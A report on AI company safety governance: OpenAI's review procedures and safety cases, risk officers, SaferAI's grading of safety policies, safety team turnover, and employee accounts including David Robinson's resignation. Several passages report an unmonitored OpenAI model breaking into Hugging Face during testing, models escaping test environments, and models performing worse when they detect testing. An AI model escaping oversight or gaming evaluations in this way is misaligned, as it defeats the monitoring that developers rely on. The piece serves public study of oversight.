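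Separate reviews before internal deployment and before launch could make it easier to stop a model. Objecting before internal deployment delays a research project, while objecting just before launch may disappoint customers and spoil a publicity campaign. But the early reviewer has less evidence, because few people have used the model.

OpenAI's new procedure covers more of a model's life than the 2025 framework, but it is less definite about who has to take part. Under the 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the reports for every deployment in scope. Under the new procedure, OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with the group and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee. This might mean only that minor steps don't need to go to the group, which would be a sensible use of its time. It could also allow staff to advance an important model without consulting the group.

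In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI argued that structured safety documentation "should be required" before anyone continues a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, which is a structured argument about a system's risks, backed by evidence. The aviation and nuclear power industries already use safety cases.

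Stelling and colleagues explain that an AI safety case usually rests on one of three arguments: the model is incapable of the harm, safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model were capable of it, or the model is unlikely to attempt it. The people who want to proceed have to make the argument. If no safety case is required, the burden of proof tends to fall on whoever objects, who may have little time to show that a model is dangerous. Requiring one could therefore strengthen a reviewer who has no formal veto, because a missing or poor argument would itself be a reason to wait.

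OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and said it was still working on a framework for these practices. Their effect will depend on who judges whether a safety case is good enough. If the team that wants to continue the run also approves its own safety case, there will be a record of its reasoning but no independent check on it.

Some of the new rules avoid the need for a judgement. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the AI company Hugging Face during testing. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that the company was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. Constantin reported that OpenAI has since made monitoring mandatory for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as its Sol model. Monitoring no longer depends on someone recognising the danger and asking for it, and a team that wants to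 run without it would need an exception.

### Decisions about internal use

Companies publish much less about internal deployment than about public releases. OpenAI's 2025 framework covers some internal deployments, including those of significant AI agents that only employees will use, if those agents substantially advance the frontier of what AI can do. The required protections depend on the type of danger. A model rated High in cybersecurity needs safeguards against its own harmful actions before "large-scale" internal deployment, which OpenAI does not define. A model rated High in biology needs security controls during development, but needs safeguards against misuse only before external deployment.

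There may be good reasons for the difference. OpenAI knows who its employees are and can restrict their access more easily than that of millions of customers. A model that can attack computer systems could be dangerous even if every employee is trustworthy. The rule is less reassuring if an employee intends harm or an outsider takes over an employee's account.

OpenAI wrote a second set of rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It applies to models that the company has deployed externally and "in some cases" internally, where the concern is that a model could get around human oversight. Its threshold for harm is much lower than that of the older *Preparedness Framework*, which is thousands of deaths or serious injuries. The newer framework includes the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths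 or $1 billion in damage in a single incident.

Under these rules, OpenAI must not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels until further measures have reduced the risk sufficiently. It must also document why it considers the risk acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. A reviewer who wants to reopen a decision could cite those conditions. The Safety Advisory Group and outside experts inform the justification "as available and appropriate", which allows OpenAI to proceed without their input.

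Reviewers may have few test results on harmful manipulation, such as using a model to interfere in an election, to consider before a launch. The governance framework covers this kind of risk, but OpenAI considers its approach exploratory and thinks monitoring after deployment may address many of these risks better than testing beforehand. If so, the authority to restrict or withdraw a model after launch would matter more for these risks than a veto over the launch.

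Public reporting on internal use is also more limited. OpenAI promised to publish its results and reasoning for "major deployments" but did not specify whether these could include a model used only by employees. Outsiders may therefore learn why OpenAI released one model but not why it let its staff use another, even if the second was more capable.

### Risk officers at Anthropic and other companies

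OpenAI's chief executive decides on its releases and is also responsible for revenue, hiring and competition. Stelling and colleagues checked whether each AI company's policy described a senior executive whose main job is managing risk, like the chief risk officer Schuett proposed.

Anthropic, which calls the post the Responsible Scaling Officer, scored highest, at 75%. Microsoft and two smaller developers, Cohere and G42, each scored 25% because they mentioned a related role without describing it in detail. The researchers credit none of the other companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, with such a post. The median score was 0%.

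Anthropic's score shows that it has named an owner in writing and described the job in some detail, but not how independent the officer is from the chief executive or whether the officer can stop a release alone. A company could score highly on this criterion whether its officer has a veto or only advises, as long as the role is well documented. A company without a risk officer could also give a veto to a committee, though Stelling and colleagues found that most policies leave it unclear who has the final decision or veto rights. OpenAI is clearer about the final decision, which rests with the chief executive.

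The companies learn from one another's policies. OpenAI acknowledged that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel those in Anthropic's policy, and that Meta's framework influenced how OpenAI chooses which dangers to track. A risk officer role would be at least as easy to copy, so its absence from most policies probably reflects a preference about who should hold power more than technical difficulty.

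### How researchers graded the policies

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve policies against 65 weighted criteria. For each score, they recorded supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggestion for improvement. They took the criteria from a proposal by Campos and colleagues, who had adapted risk management from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking to AI.

The criteria fall into four groups. Risk identification covers how a company looks for dangers, including unfamiliar ones. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk it will accept and how it measures that risk. Risk treatment covers its protections. Governance covers who makes decisions, who advises on and challenges those decisions, audit, board oversight, the company's attitude to risk, and its openness to outsiders.

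Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it adopted the best commitment in any of the policies for each criterion.

| Area | Median company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
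| Overall | 18% | 54% |

A ceiling can be high even when every company does badly. If one company scored 80% for its audits and 0% for its board, and another did the reverse, each would average 40% but the ceiling would be 80%. Copying might be harder than the calculation implies, because one company's rules may not fit another's structure. For example, a company can't let its chief executive make every final decision and also give a committee a veto.

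Governance has the widest gap between the median and the ceiling, at 55 percentage points. One explanation the researchers offer is that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, whereas some methods for analysing the risks of frontier AI are still being developed. If they are right, most companies don't need new science to write much better rules about who checks a decision. Yet seven of the twelve companies scored 0% for involving internal auditors.

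The weak scores for risk analysis also affect who can stop a release, because clear limits give some authority to people who have no formal power. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Suppose a policy prohibited release if outside testers could get dangerous instructions from a model in more than one attempt in a thousand. A junior tester who found a rate of five in a thousand could show that the launch would break the rule. If the policy prohibited only "unacceptable" risk, the same tester would have to persuade an executive that this rate was unacceptable.

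Many companies also leave themselves discretion with phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", even for decisions as important as pausing development. OpenAI, for instance, promises independent testing of a model's capabilities only if it decides that a deployment warrants deeper tests, and only "when available and feasible". Some flexibility is necessary, since a suitable outside tester may not exist for a new danger. But an outsider can't show that OpenAI broke this promise without knowing what it decided and why.

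The researchers were connected to the standard they used. They did the work at SaferAI, which had already published its own ratings of companies' safety policies, and one of them, Siméon Campos, was also lead author of the proposal behind the criteria. Someone who thinks AI companies should not be organised like banks or nuclear operators could reject the weights and reach a different ranking. The researchers published their reasoning for each score, so a critic can at least identify where they disagree.

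### What the grades leave out

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involves judgement, that they assessed whether commitments were present more than how good they were, and that written commitments may not reflect practice. A company's policy could fail to mention a head of safety whom everyone obeys, or could give an officer authority that executives ignore.

The Hugging Face incident shows how little a policy document can reveal about what a company will do. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI listed an AI monitor that supervises another model's actions as a possible safeguard, but cautioned that its examples were not a definitive list of what it would use. Readers could not have known from the framework that the model that later escaped would run without such a monitor.

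An overall score can also hide who has the power to stop a release. A company that gives a safety officer a veto but writes little about audits or risk culture could easily score lower than one that describes every procedure carefully but lets the chief executive ignore them all. The individual governance scores are therefore more informative than the total on this question.

Grades can also affect what companies write. A poor public score gives a company a reason to add commitments from a competitor's policy. The law may have the opposite effect. California can fine large developers for violating their own published frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise less or use vaguer language. A company's score might then fall because its lawyers became more cautious, even if it tests its models the same way as before.

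Some assessments cover more than these policies. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, publishes an AI Safety Index with 33 indicators in six areas, by Stelling and colleagues' count. Such an index can credit safety practices that a company discloses elsewhere. If a safety officer objected in a meeting and the chief executive overruled them, neither kind of assessment would show it unless someone disclosed it.

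## Safety staff numbers and team reorganisations since 2022

The team responsible for much of the testing under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* had at least three heads between the framework's first version, in December 2023, and the summer of 2026. None of the three stayed a year. Written rules can remain in place after the people who carry them out have left, so readers can't tell from the rules alone whether anyone experienced was doing the work.

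### Two teams that closed in 2024

OpenAI's Superalignment team began in 2023 to study how to control AI systems far more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike led it. OpenAI pledged 20% of its computing power to the effort, according to TNW. Both leaders resigned in May 2024. OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into broader research, as Morris (2024) reported in Fortune. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI that April, said in Goldman's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) that some of those who stayed had joined teams where they could work on similar projects.

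Some of the work therefore continued, but with less protection. Researchers who join a larger group have to compete for computing power with colleagues building the next model, and there may be nobody whose job is to argue for their share. A dedicated team had not solved that problem either. Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry, cites a Fortune report that OpenAI never gave its Superalignment team the computing power it had promised.

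OpenAI's AGI Readiness team worked on policy and studied how prepared the company and the wider world were for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. The team's head, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024 after more than six years at OpenAI, saying he wanted more independence and freedom to publish. Business Insider reported that OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its members to other parts of the company.

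Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board, later testified in the court case between Elon Musk and Sam Altman. He said other teams were doing some of the research that Superalignment and AGI Readiness used to do, according to *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, an item in The Verge's trial coverage. The rest of that research may have stopped, but the item doesn't identify it.

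Turnover that year also affected the committee Kolter now chairs. When OpenAI created it in May 2024, the members included Altman and five other senior staff: Aleksander Madry, who ran Preparedness; Lilian Weng, who ran safety systems; John Schulman, who led alignment; the head of security; and the new chief scientist. Obsolete found that by April 2025, only the head of security and the chief scientist were still in the same or similar jobs. Schulman had left for Anthropic, Weng had also left the company, and OpenAI had moved Madry to other work.

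### Three heads of Preparedness

OpenAI replaced the heads of Preparedness without closing the team.

| Head | In the post | Next job |
|---|---|---|
| Aleksander Madry | October 2023 to July 2024 | AI reasoning, at OpenAI |
| Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | July 2024 to about March 2025 | Healthcare uses of AI, at OpenAI |
| Dylan Scandinaro | February to July 2026 | Implications of AI that improves itself, at OpenAI |

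OpenAI did not announce Madry's removal. It told CNBC that he would still work on core AI safety in his new role (*OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*). Candela took over, and Tejal Patwardhan managed daily operations.

Candela left the post about three weeks before OpenAI published the second version of the framework. A spokesperson told Obsolete that Candela had been closely involved in preparing it. The spokesperson also said that, under a new structure, several teams shared the preparedness work and the Safety Advisory Group handled all governance. Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at OpenAI for five years, chaired the group.

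OpenAI hired Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026. If nobody held the post between Candela and him, it was vacant for about ten months. The three men served for roughly nine, eight and five months. A head who stays that long can oversee a launch but may leave before learning which of the team's warnings proved right.

All three stayed at OpenAI when they left the post, so their former colleagues could still ask them for advice. Leadership of the larger Safety Systems group was also steadier. Johannes Heidecke joined OpenAI in 2021, succeeded Weng in 2024 and stayed until July 2026. His work included the preparedness tests, so the tests had some continuity while the heads of Preparedness changed.

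### Safety moves under research

WIRED reported Heidecke's departure on 10 July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). The reorganisation behind it placed the safety teams under Mia (Amelia) Glaese, previously vice president of research and head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at OpenAI, became interim head of safety systems, reporting to Glaese.

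The teams kept their work, but a safety manager who wanted more time than Glaese would allow now had to appeal to Glaese's superiors. An executive with both jobs can, however, order researchers to fix a problem without negotiating with another department. The new reporting line doesn't show which effect was stronger.

Several other people left the same month. Joshua Achiam, the chief futurist, announced that he was leaving after almost nine years. Agarwal also left, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*. She had become chair of the Safety Advisory Group in about February 2025, but the chair's term is one year, so she may no longer have held the post when she left.

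There is little evidence that these departures were a purge of cautious people. Gizmodo (2026) joked about how quickly OpenAI's safety leaders leave, but acknowledged that there was no direct evidence that Heidecke's exit was part of an effort to cut safety procedures and release products faster. Another possible explanation is that the young industry is still working out where in development its safety checks belong.

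### Whether OpenAI disbanded the preparedness team

In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July and assigned the areas it covered to senior staff in existing teams. An OpenAI spokesperson denied this in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), saying, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain, "our head of safety".

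Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) apologised for its earlier version and said the site understood that the only change was that Scandinaro no longer headed the team. TNW added OpenAI's denial to its article, admitted that it should have sought comment first, and noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

Nobody disputes that OpenAI divided the work by subject, but there is disagreement about whether those subjects still belong to one team. Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that restructuring would create "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". He seems to be describing more than a change to one man's job, although he may have been talking about the wider reorganisation in July.

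Part of the dispute may be over the word "team". OpenAI said in April 2025 that several teams shared the preparedness work, but a year later Kolter still listed a preparedness team among the company's safety groups in his testimony. The company may therefore use the name for people in different parts of the organisation. If so, the team still exists in that sense, but a reporter looking for one group with one manager could reasonably conclude that it doesn't.

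The three subjects match the kinds of severe risk that OpenAI measures under its framework, so each has someone responsible for it. Problems that affect more than one subject could be harder to handle. For example, if the cybersecurity lead finds that a model performs worse when it detects that it is being tested, the biology lead needs to know at once, because a reassuring score on a biological weapons test may then mean very little. A head of Preparedness would have had the job of passing this on. Without one, the task falls to Jain, who also runs the rest of the safety work, or to the Safety Advisory Group, which may not see the results until the reports are finished.

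Scandinaro left the post, and OpenAI named no successor when it answered the press in August. This doesn't establish that the company dissolved the team. OpenAI could resolve much of the uncertainty by saying who, if anyone, is responsible for combining the three leads' findings on a new model.

Journalists also disagree about how many safety teams OpenAI has closed. TNW counted three in its article on the dispute: Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Preparedness. Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli* also listed Mission Alignment, but still called Preparedness the third to close. Gizmodo's timeline, published before the dispute, listed only Superalignment and Mission Alignment as dissolved. The total depends on whether Preparedness closed and whether Mission Alignment, a seven-person group set up to promote the company's mission, was a safety team.

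### The ethicist's departure and Madry's return

Chloé Bakalar joined OpenAI in August 2025 and left in July 2026. OpenAI did not announce her departure, and the news came out in August, according to The Free Press Journal's *Who Is Chloe Bakalar?* (2026).

After other leaders left, OpenAI named an interim successor to Heidecke and said which subjects the remaining preparedness leaders covered, but it named nobody to take over Bakalar's work on ethics. In June, an employee worried about people becoming emotionally attached to a chatbot might have taken the question to Bakalar. By August, no single person had that job, though colleagues who study the effects of chatbots on users might still have been able to help.

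Madry, the first head of Preparedness, left OpenAI in May 2026 to work on how AI could transform the economy. He announced his return on 19 October and wrote that AI progress had entered "a different regime" since he left, according to La Nación's *Prioridad central* (2026). Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, said he had asked Madry to come back and work with him on the pace and implications of AI progress and how these should influence the strategy of OpenAI and the wider industry.

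Infobae (2026) noted that neither man gave Madry a formal title, and expected him to help decide which safety controls should accompany the most capable models. Pachocki's post was mostly about strategy. Because the chief scientist wants his advice, Madry could have more influence than he had as head of Preparedness. But advising on strategy does not make him responsible for examining any particular model, and Pachocki did not say that Madry would run Preparedness again.

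OpenAI lost another specialist shortly before he returned. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that accompany its major launches, resigned in early October. His job shows that a company can put someone in charge of a task without mentioning that role in its policy, and can then lose that person without breaking the policy.

### Reorganisations at other companies

Meta and Microsoft closed comparable teams before OpenAI did. In September 2022, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had disbanded its Responsible Innovation team, about two dozen engineers, ethicists and others who looked for possible harms in the company's products. Meta said most of them would do similar work elsewhere in the company. In November 2023, The Information reported that Meta was splitting up a separate Responsible AI team and moving most of its members to generative AI products.

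Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team in March 2023, according to the newsletter Platformer. The team had about 30 members at its largest, in 2020, and about seven after a reorganisation in October 2022. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets rules for the whole company, but the layoffs removed some of the people who had helped product designers apply such rules. Microsoft said it had also added people to this work in its product teams.

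In April 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced that Responsible AI teams in its research division would move to Google DeepMind, to be closer to where the company builds its models. OpenAI gave much the same reason for its reorganisation two years later.

Less information is available on xAI. When Elon Musk responded to reports that the company had no safety team left, he defended not having one but did not say how many people did safety work. Some employees may well have tested models or written filters as part of other jobs. With no team or list of duties to refer to, outsiders cannot tell how many did so, or whether anyone noticed when they stopped.

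Anthropic reportedly transferred about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in August 2026. Much reliability work consists of keeping a service running, so the transfer doesn't mean that Anthropic gained 150 people who test models for dangerous abilities. But better security can prevent the theft of a model and make it harder for a model to get out of a test environment.

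Specialists also move between these companies. Schulman went from OpenAI to Anthropic, and Scandinaro went the other way. Each move counts as a loss for one employer, but the industry kept their expertise.

### How many people work on safety

Published counts of safety staff are rare, and they cover different groups of people.

| Date | Number | Who is included | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
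| 2024, up to August | About 30, falling to about 16 | OpenAI staff working on the safety of future AGI | Kokotajlo, a former employee |
| Early 2026 | 7 | OpenAI's Mission Alignment team when it closed | Platformer |
| By mid-May 2026 | About 200 | People working on safety at OpenAI | Kolter, in court |
| July 2026 | 1, falling to 0 | Dedicated ethicists at OpenAI | A person familiar with the role |

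Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that all seven employees on the Mission Alignment team moved to other teams.

Kokotajlo's figures imply that nearly half of the staff in his group left within months. Besides Sutskever and Leike, Goldman named eight of those who left that year, including Schulman. Kokotajlo had already left OpenAI when he gave the August figure, and he was critical of the company, so the exact numbers deserve some caution. He also excluded people who worked on the safety of OpenAI's existing products.

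Kolter's figure covers far more kinds of work than Kokotajlo's. He listed the safety systems team, which works on safeguards and tests; the preparedness team; the alignment team; the model policy team, which writes the document describing how models should behave; and other teams that carry out investigations. Kolter's 200 and Kokotajlo's 16 therefore don't show that OpenAI's safety staff grew more than twelvefold in under two years. Most of the people Kolter counted may do jobs that Kokotajlo would have excluded in 2024.

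A newspaper columnist's estimate illustrates the same difficulty. In March, Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people focused on making AI safe might all fit on one transatlantic flight. A large airliner seats perhaps 300 or 400 passengers, so if OpenAI alone had 200 such people, they would fill at least half the seats, leaving the rest for Anthropic, Google, Meta and all other companies. Olson called her figure a rough estimate, and she probably used a narrower definition than Kolter did.

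These counts also come without OpenAI's total headcount at the time, so it is hard to say what share of its staff the company devotes to safety. That share can fall even as the number of safety staff rises. If a company grew from 2,000 to 5,000 employees and its safety staff grew from 200 to 300, the share would drop from 10% to 6%.

A more useful count would separate full-time safety staff from people who do some safety work alongside another job, and would break the total down by function. If a company reported 120 people on abuse monitoring, 50 on alignment research and 30 on tests before launch, a reader could compare the 30 testers with the number of models it planned to release, which a single total of 200 doesn't allow. Companies that spread safety work across many employees would find this count harder to produce, since they would have to estimate how much of each engineer's week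 went on it.

### From staffing to releases

The record is good evidence of turnover at the top of OpenAI's safety organisation, but weaker evidence that OpenAI treats safety staff worse than other employees, because the company has lost leaders of many kinds. Business Insider counted twelve executives who had left OpenAI in 2026, including the people running operations and sales, according to TNW's August article. One source told Axios that OpenAI was clearing out underperforming leaders and that this was overdue. A critic would need departure rates for safety staff and for everyone else to show that safety was less stable than the rest of the company.

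Turnover doesn't show how good the work was, either. Scandinaro was still head of Preparedness in mid-July 2026, when OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had a dedicated team with its own head and, if Kolter was right, about 200 people working on safety, but it still underestimated what the model could do. In August, after the reorganisation and Scandinaro's move, the company held back its Astra model because of the model's possible cyber capabilities.

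The team may still have made a difference. The August decision depended on tests and thresholds that its members may have developed much earlier, so some of the benefit of their work could have appeared only after OpenAI reorganised the team. The break-in had also given the company's leaders a strong reason to be careful, whoever was advising them. OpenAI has not said who decided to slow Astra down, so the sequence of events doesn't show whether the new structure is better or worse than the old one.

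A company can also cut the time for safety work without cutting staff, and staff counts would not show the change. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had reduced the time for testing its models from months to days. OpenAI told Obsolete that its safety practices were still rigorous and that it was not very fair to describe testing as reduced.

Headcounts also don't show whom the staff report to. The 200 people Kolter described work for OpenAI's management, while his committee is supposed to check management's decisions. A sharp critic of the company told Fortune (2025) that he was "cautiously optimistic" about the committee, particularly if it could hire staff. Even a few people reporting to the directors could examine a test report before a launch and tell them what management's summary had left out.

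## What employees and former employees report

Employees and former employees describe two different problems. Some say that nobody had the job of making AI products safe or fair, so volunteers did it or it went undone. Others had the job, sometimes a senior one, but say they couldn't get the time, computing power or launch changes they thought necessary. A company can fix the first problem by appointing someone. If it has the second, executives may overrule the new person too, so the number of people in these roles doesn't show whether managers listen to them.

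*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence. It reviews 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, in which researchers questioned or observed people who work on AI in companies. Most of the studies used interviews, with an average of 27 participants, and only two used controlled experiments. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had published studies of this kind, so they know the field well but are not independent of it.

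"Responsible AI" in these studies covers fairness, transparency, privacy and accountability as well as safety. Much of this work concerns software for banks, hospitals or employers, so the review is better evidence of how companies treat the staff who do it than of how well any frontier developer tests its models.

### From volunteers to appointed staff

In late 2019, responsible-AI work often had no clear owner. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) describes interviews with 26 people at 19 organisations, most of them in the United States. The researchers looked for people whose work directly affected AI products, left out those who only did research, and found some participants through others. Eleven of the 26 did their responsible-AI work outside their official jobs, and 14 worked alone. One said that people faced the question "Whose job is this?" because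 the subject was so new.

The volunteers did find faults, and in several cases a company created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models headed for deployment. This partly supports the view that people close to a model will notice its faults. But many volunteers had trouble fitting the work into their performance evaluations, and some risked their careers to do it. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that most employees will neglect such work if their employer rewards only their other tasks.

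From 2023 onwards, researchers met more people who did this work as their job. Deng and colleagues list engineers, designers, ethics specialists and policy analysts with dedicated responsible-AI positions. Developers in earlier studies had sometimes discovered bias by chance or started testing for it after a casual conversation, but many in later studies described established procedures. Some employers had also made good documentation part of employees' performance targets, which helps correct the imbalance that the volunteers faced.

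The earlier and later studies mostly questioned different people, which weakens the comparison. Once companies have created a job title, researchers can easily find and interview the people who hold it. In one study in the review, Vaast avoided part of this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They perceived a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important, but this change in attitudes doesn't necessarily mean that anyone gained more power over products.

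Appointing specialists also doesn't determine what other employees do. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) is about "non-champions", employees who encounter responsible-AI problems in their ordinary work but are not already motivated to lead on them. Shared responsibility depends heavily on these people. The remark in the title illustrates how it can fail, because an engineer who thinks the duty doesn't apply to a model won't check it or tell anyone that the check is missing.

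### Staff with a title but little influence

A dedicated role can still carry very little power. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), a qualitative study of AI ethics workers, describes companies whose policies did not match what their staff did or the results. The companies put products and their performance metrics first, and ethics workers had to "rely on influence and charismatic authority rather than formal structure". The researchers call these workers ethics entrepreneurs because they had to promote their cause around the organisation with little support and often at high personal risk. The risk could be especially acute for people from marginalised backgrounds.

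If a head of safety can delay a launch only because the product managers trust her, her successor may need months to earn the same trust. OpenAI's three heads of Preparedness each held the job for about five to nine months. A written power to delay launches would have passed to each new head on the first day.

More than 120 of the 161 studies reviewed by Deng and colleagues mention that companies often gave responsible-AI work a lower priority than other AI development. The complaint is unlikely to come from just a few unhappy teams, since it recurs from 2019 to 2025, across different researchers and many kinds of job. However, the share of studies doesn't show what share of companies do this, because some companies may appear in several studies and dissatisfied staff may be more willing to be interviewed.

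Staff said responsible-release work was severely understaffed. Companies tended to assign software engineers and data scientists to build models, which left few people with the technical skill to test them. Even the mid-level and senior leaders responsible for this work often spent their hiring budgets on product and model development. Start-ups had even fewer resources to spare than large technology companies.

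Testers also often had to work within schedules and budgets set by the people building the model or product. Participants in two studies, from 2024 and 2025, said they had time for only superficial bias checks. Many studies also report that leaders resisted employees' proposals that would cost money or delay a launch. These reports are the closest this research comes to describing the go/no-go decision. The research mostly relies on employees' accounts, and an executive might reply that some of the proposed delays weren't justified.

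A rule requiring the work may not help if nobody can do it. In a small number of studies of finance, human resources and healthcare, organisations often formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned people with the necessary expertise. Lack of knowledge was nearly as common a theme in the review as low priority. In one study, many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding what they meant, then picked some to justify their model. Putting someone who can't interpret a test in charge may be worse than having nobody in charge, because colleagues will assume that someone has dealt with the problem.

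Staff who lacked power of their own often used outside pressure to gain influence. Some of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed asked in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem. In later studies, employees pointed to regulations or to customers who wanted to know how a model reached its decisions. The tactic fits Helen Toner's doubts about what companies will do without outside pressure. It also favours risks that a journalist, regulator or customer would recognise, which might not include a model's tendency to behave differently during tests.

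Rakova and colleagues also held a workshop at a machine learning conference, where 13 small groups discussed how an imaginary AI company could improve. One recommendation was to give people at several levels of an organisation a veto. The participants were a self-selected group with an interest in responsible AI, so the recommendation is evidence of what such people want, not of how well vetoes work. The interviewees also hoped that their employers would build responsible-AI work into every part of the organisation. Neither group seems to have seen a conflict between giving some people more power and spreading the work across the organisation.

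### What engineers can do about a concern

When responsibility is shared, much depends on whether an ordinary engineer who sees a problem can get it fixed. In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) asked software engineers whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they were asked to work on. They recruited through social media, programming forums and a developer meetup, received 115 survey responses between May and August 2022, and interviewed 21 of the respondents. The researchers say their results can't show how common any concern is, because people with concerns were more likely to respond. About a third of those who gave their employer's size worked at firms with 1,000 or more people, and many had jobs unrelated to AI.

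The engineers' chances of getting a concern addressed depended partly on how much they were asking the company to give up. One reported a possible safety bug in simulations of construction cranes, after accidents had made everyone nervous. Colleagues welcomed the report, investigated it thoroughly and traced the problem to a data entry error. Another engineer suggested making a virtual reality product usable with one hand, and was told that nobody had asked for it. A third worked on fraud prevention for a payday lender and objected to the lending itself. He saw no point in raising this, because "you're actually asking to shut down the business".

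The same scale applies to an AI release. An engineer who finds a hole in a filter is asking for a repair, which the product team probably wants too. One who thinks the model should not have internet access is asking the company to drop a feature. One who thinks the model is too dangerous to launch is asking the company to give up months of work and possibly a lead over its competitors. Shared responsibility should work best for repairs. A dedicated owner with real authority would help most with the largest requests, where an engineer has the least chance of success and the most to lose by asking.

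Widder and colleagues found that engineers' financial insecurity, immigration status, workplace culture and employers' incentives all limited what they could do about their ethical concerns. Even relatively powerful engineers often could not resolve these concerns, so training staff to recognise ethical problems would not be enough.

A larger survey supports this, though it covers software developers in general. Researchers at the University of Oslo and the Peace Research Institute Oslo published results from 421 developers in January 2026, according to IT Brew (2026). Over half had felt regret about the social impact of a project at their current company, and most said they would turn a blind eye if work put them in a compromising position. Regret may come long after a launch, when it is too late for a warning. But the second finding is relevant to the invented example earlier, in which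 shared work did badly because engineers reported only half of the faults they found. The survey doesn't measure the actual reporting rate, but it suggests that a company should not assume a high one.

### Robinson's criticism of OpenAI

David Robinson held a dedicated role close to OpenAI's releases. In three and a half years at the company, he helped draft its *Preparedness Framework* and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. On 3 October 2026, days after resigning, he explained his reasons in an essay in The Atlantic.

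Robinson wrote that as OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next", it was not taking the care he believed necessary. His explanation, quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, is mostly about culture. He thought that humility would not come naturally to people who had succeeded through extreme confidence, and that their approach to safety began with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise". He therefore criticised the company's reliance on iterative deployment.

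He could observe some of this directly, since someone who oversees 12 safety reports can see how quickly one launch follows another and how much time colleagues have to gather evidence. His claim that trial and error will become too dangerous as models improve is a forecast, and people with the same experience could disagree with it. His judgement that the company took too little care rests partly on what he saw and partly on how much care he thinks such models require, a standard he takes from nuclear power and aviation. Someone who expects AI failures to be easier to reverse than a reactor accident would set a lower standard.

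OpenAI rejected his description. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down", according to Gulf News' *OpenAI safety employee quits, calls for nuclear-level AI safeguards*. The company also said it was strengthening the security of its test environments, working more with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring to catch worrying behaviour earlier.

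The reply answers part of the criticism. OpenAI had paused training and delayed a model in the months before Robinson left, so safety findings could change its plans. But a pause after an incident also fits Robinson's description of a company that fixes problems once they appear. A better answer would be a case in which OpenAI slowed down because of a danger its staff had predicted but that had not yet caused any trouble. The August restrictions on Astra come close, but they came less than a month after the Hugging Face break-in.

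Robinson wanted AI companies to rely more on safety expertise from other fields. He also wanted more capable models to be built only after new science could ensure that they would "make safe choices when we aren't looking". A company could partly meet the first request by hiring people who have run safety programmes at airlines or power stations, but no appointment would meet the second until researchers had developed that science.

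His account weakens the case for dedicated roles as the main solution, because he was in charge of OpenAI's safety reports and concluded that the company was still not careful enough. One explanation is that he could describe risks but had no authority to stop a launch. His own explanation implies that if the executives who hold that authority share the optimism he described, a safety officer chosen from among them might have a veto and hardly ever use it.

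### Other departures

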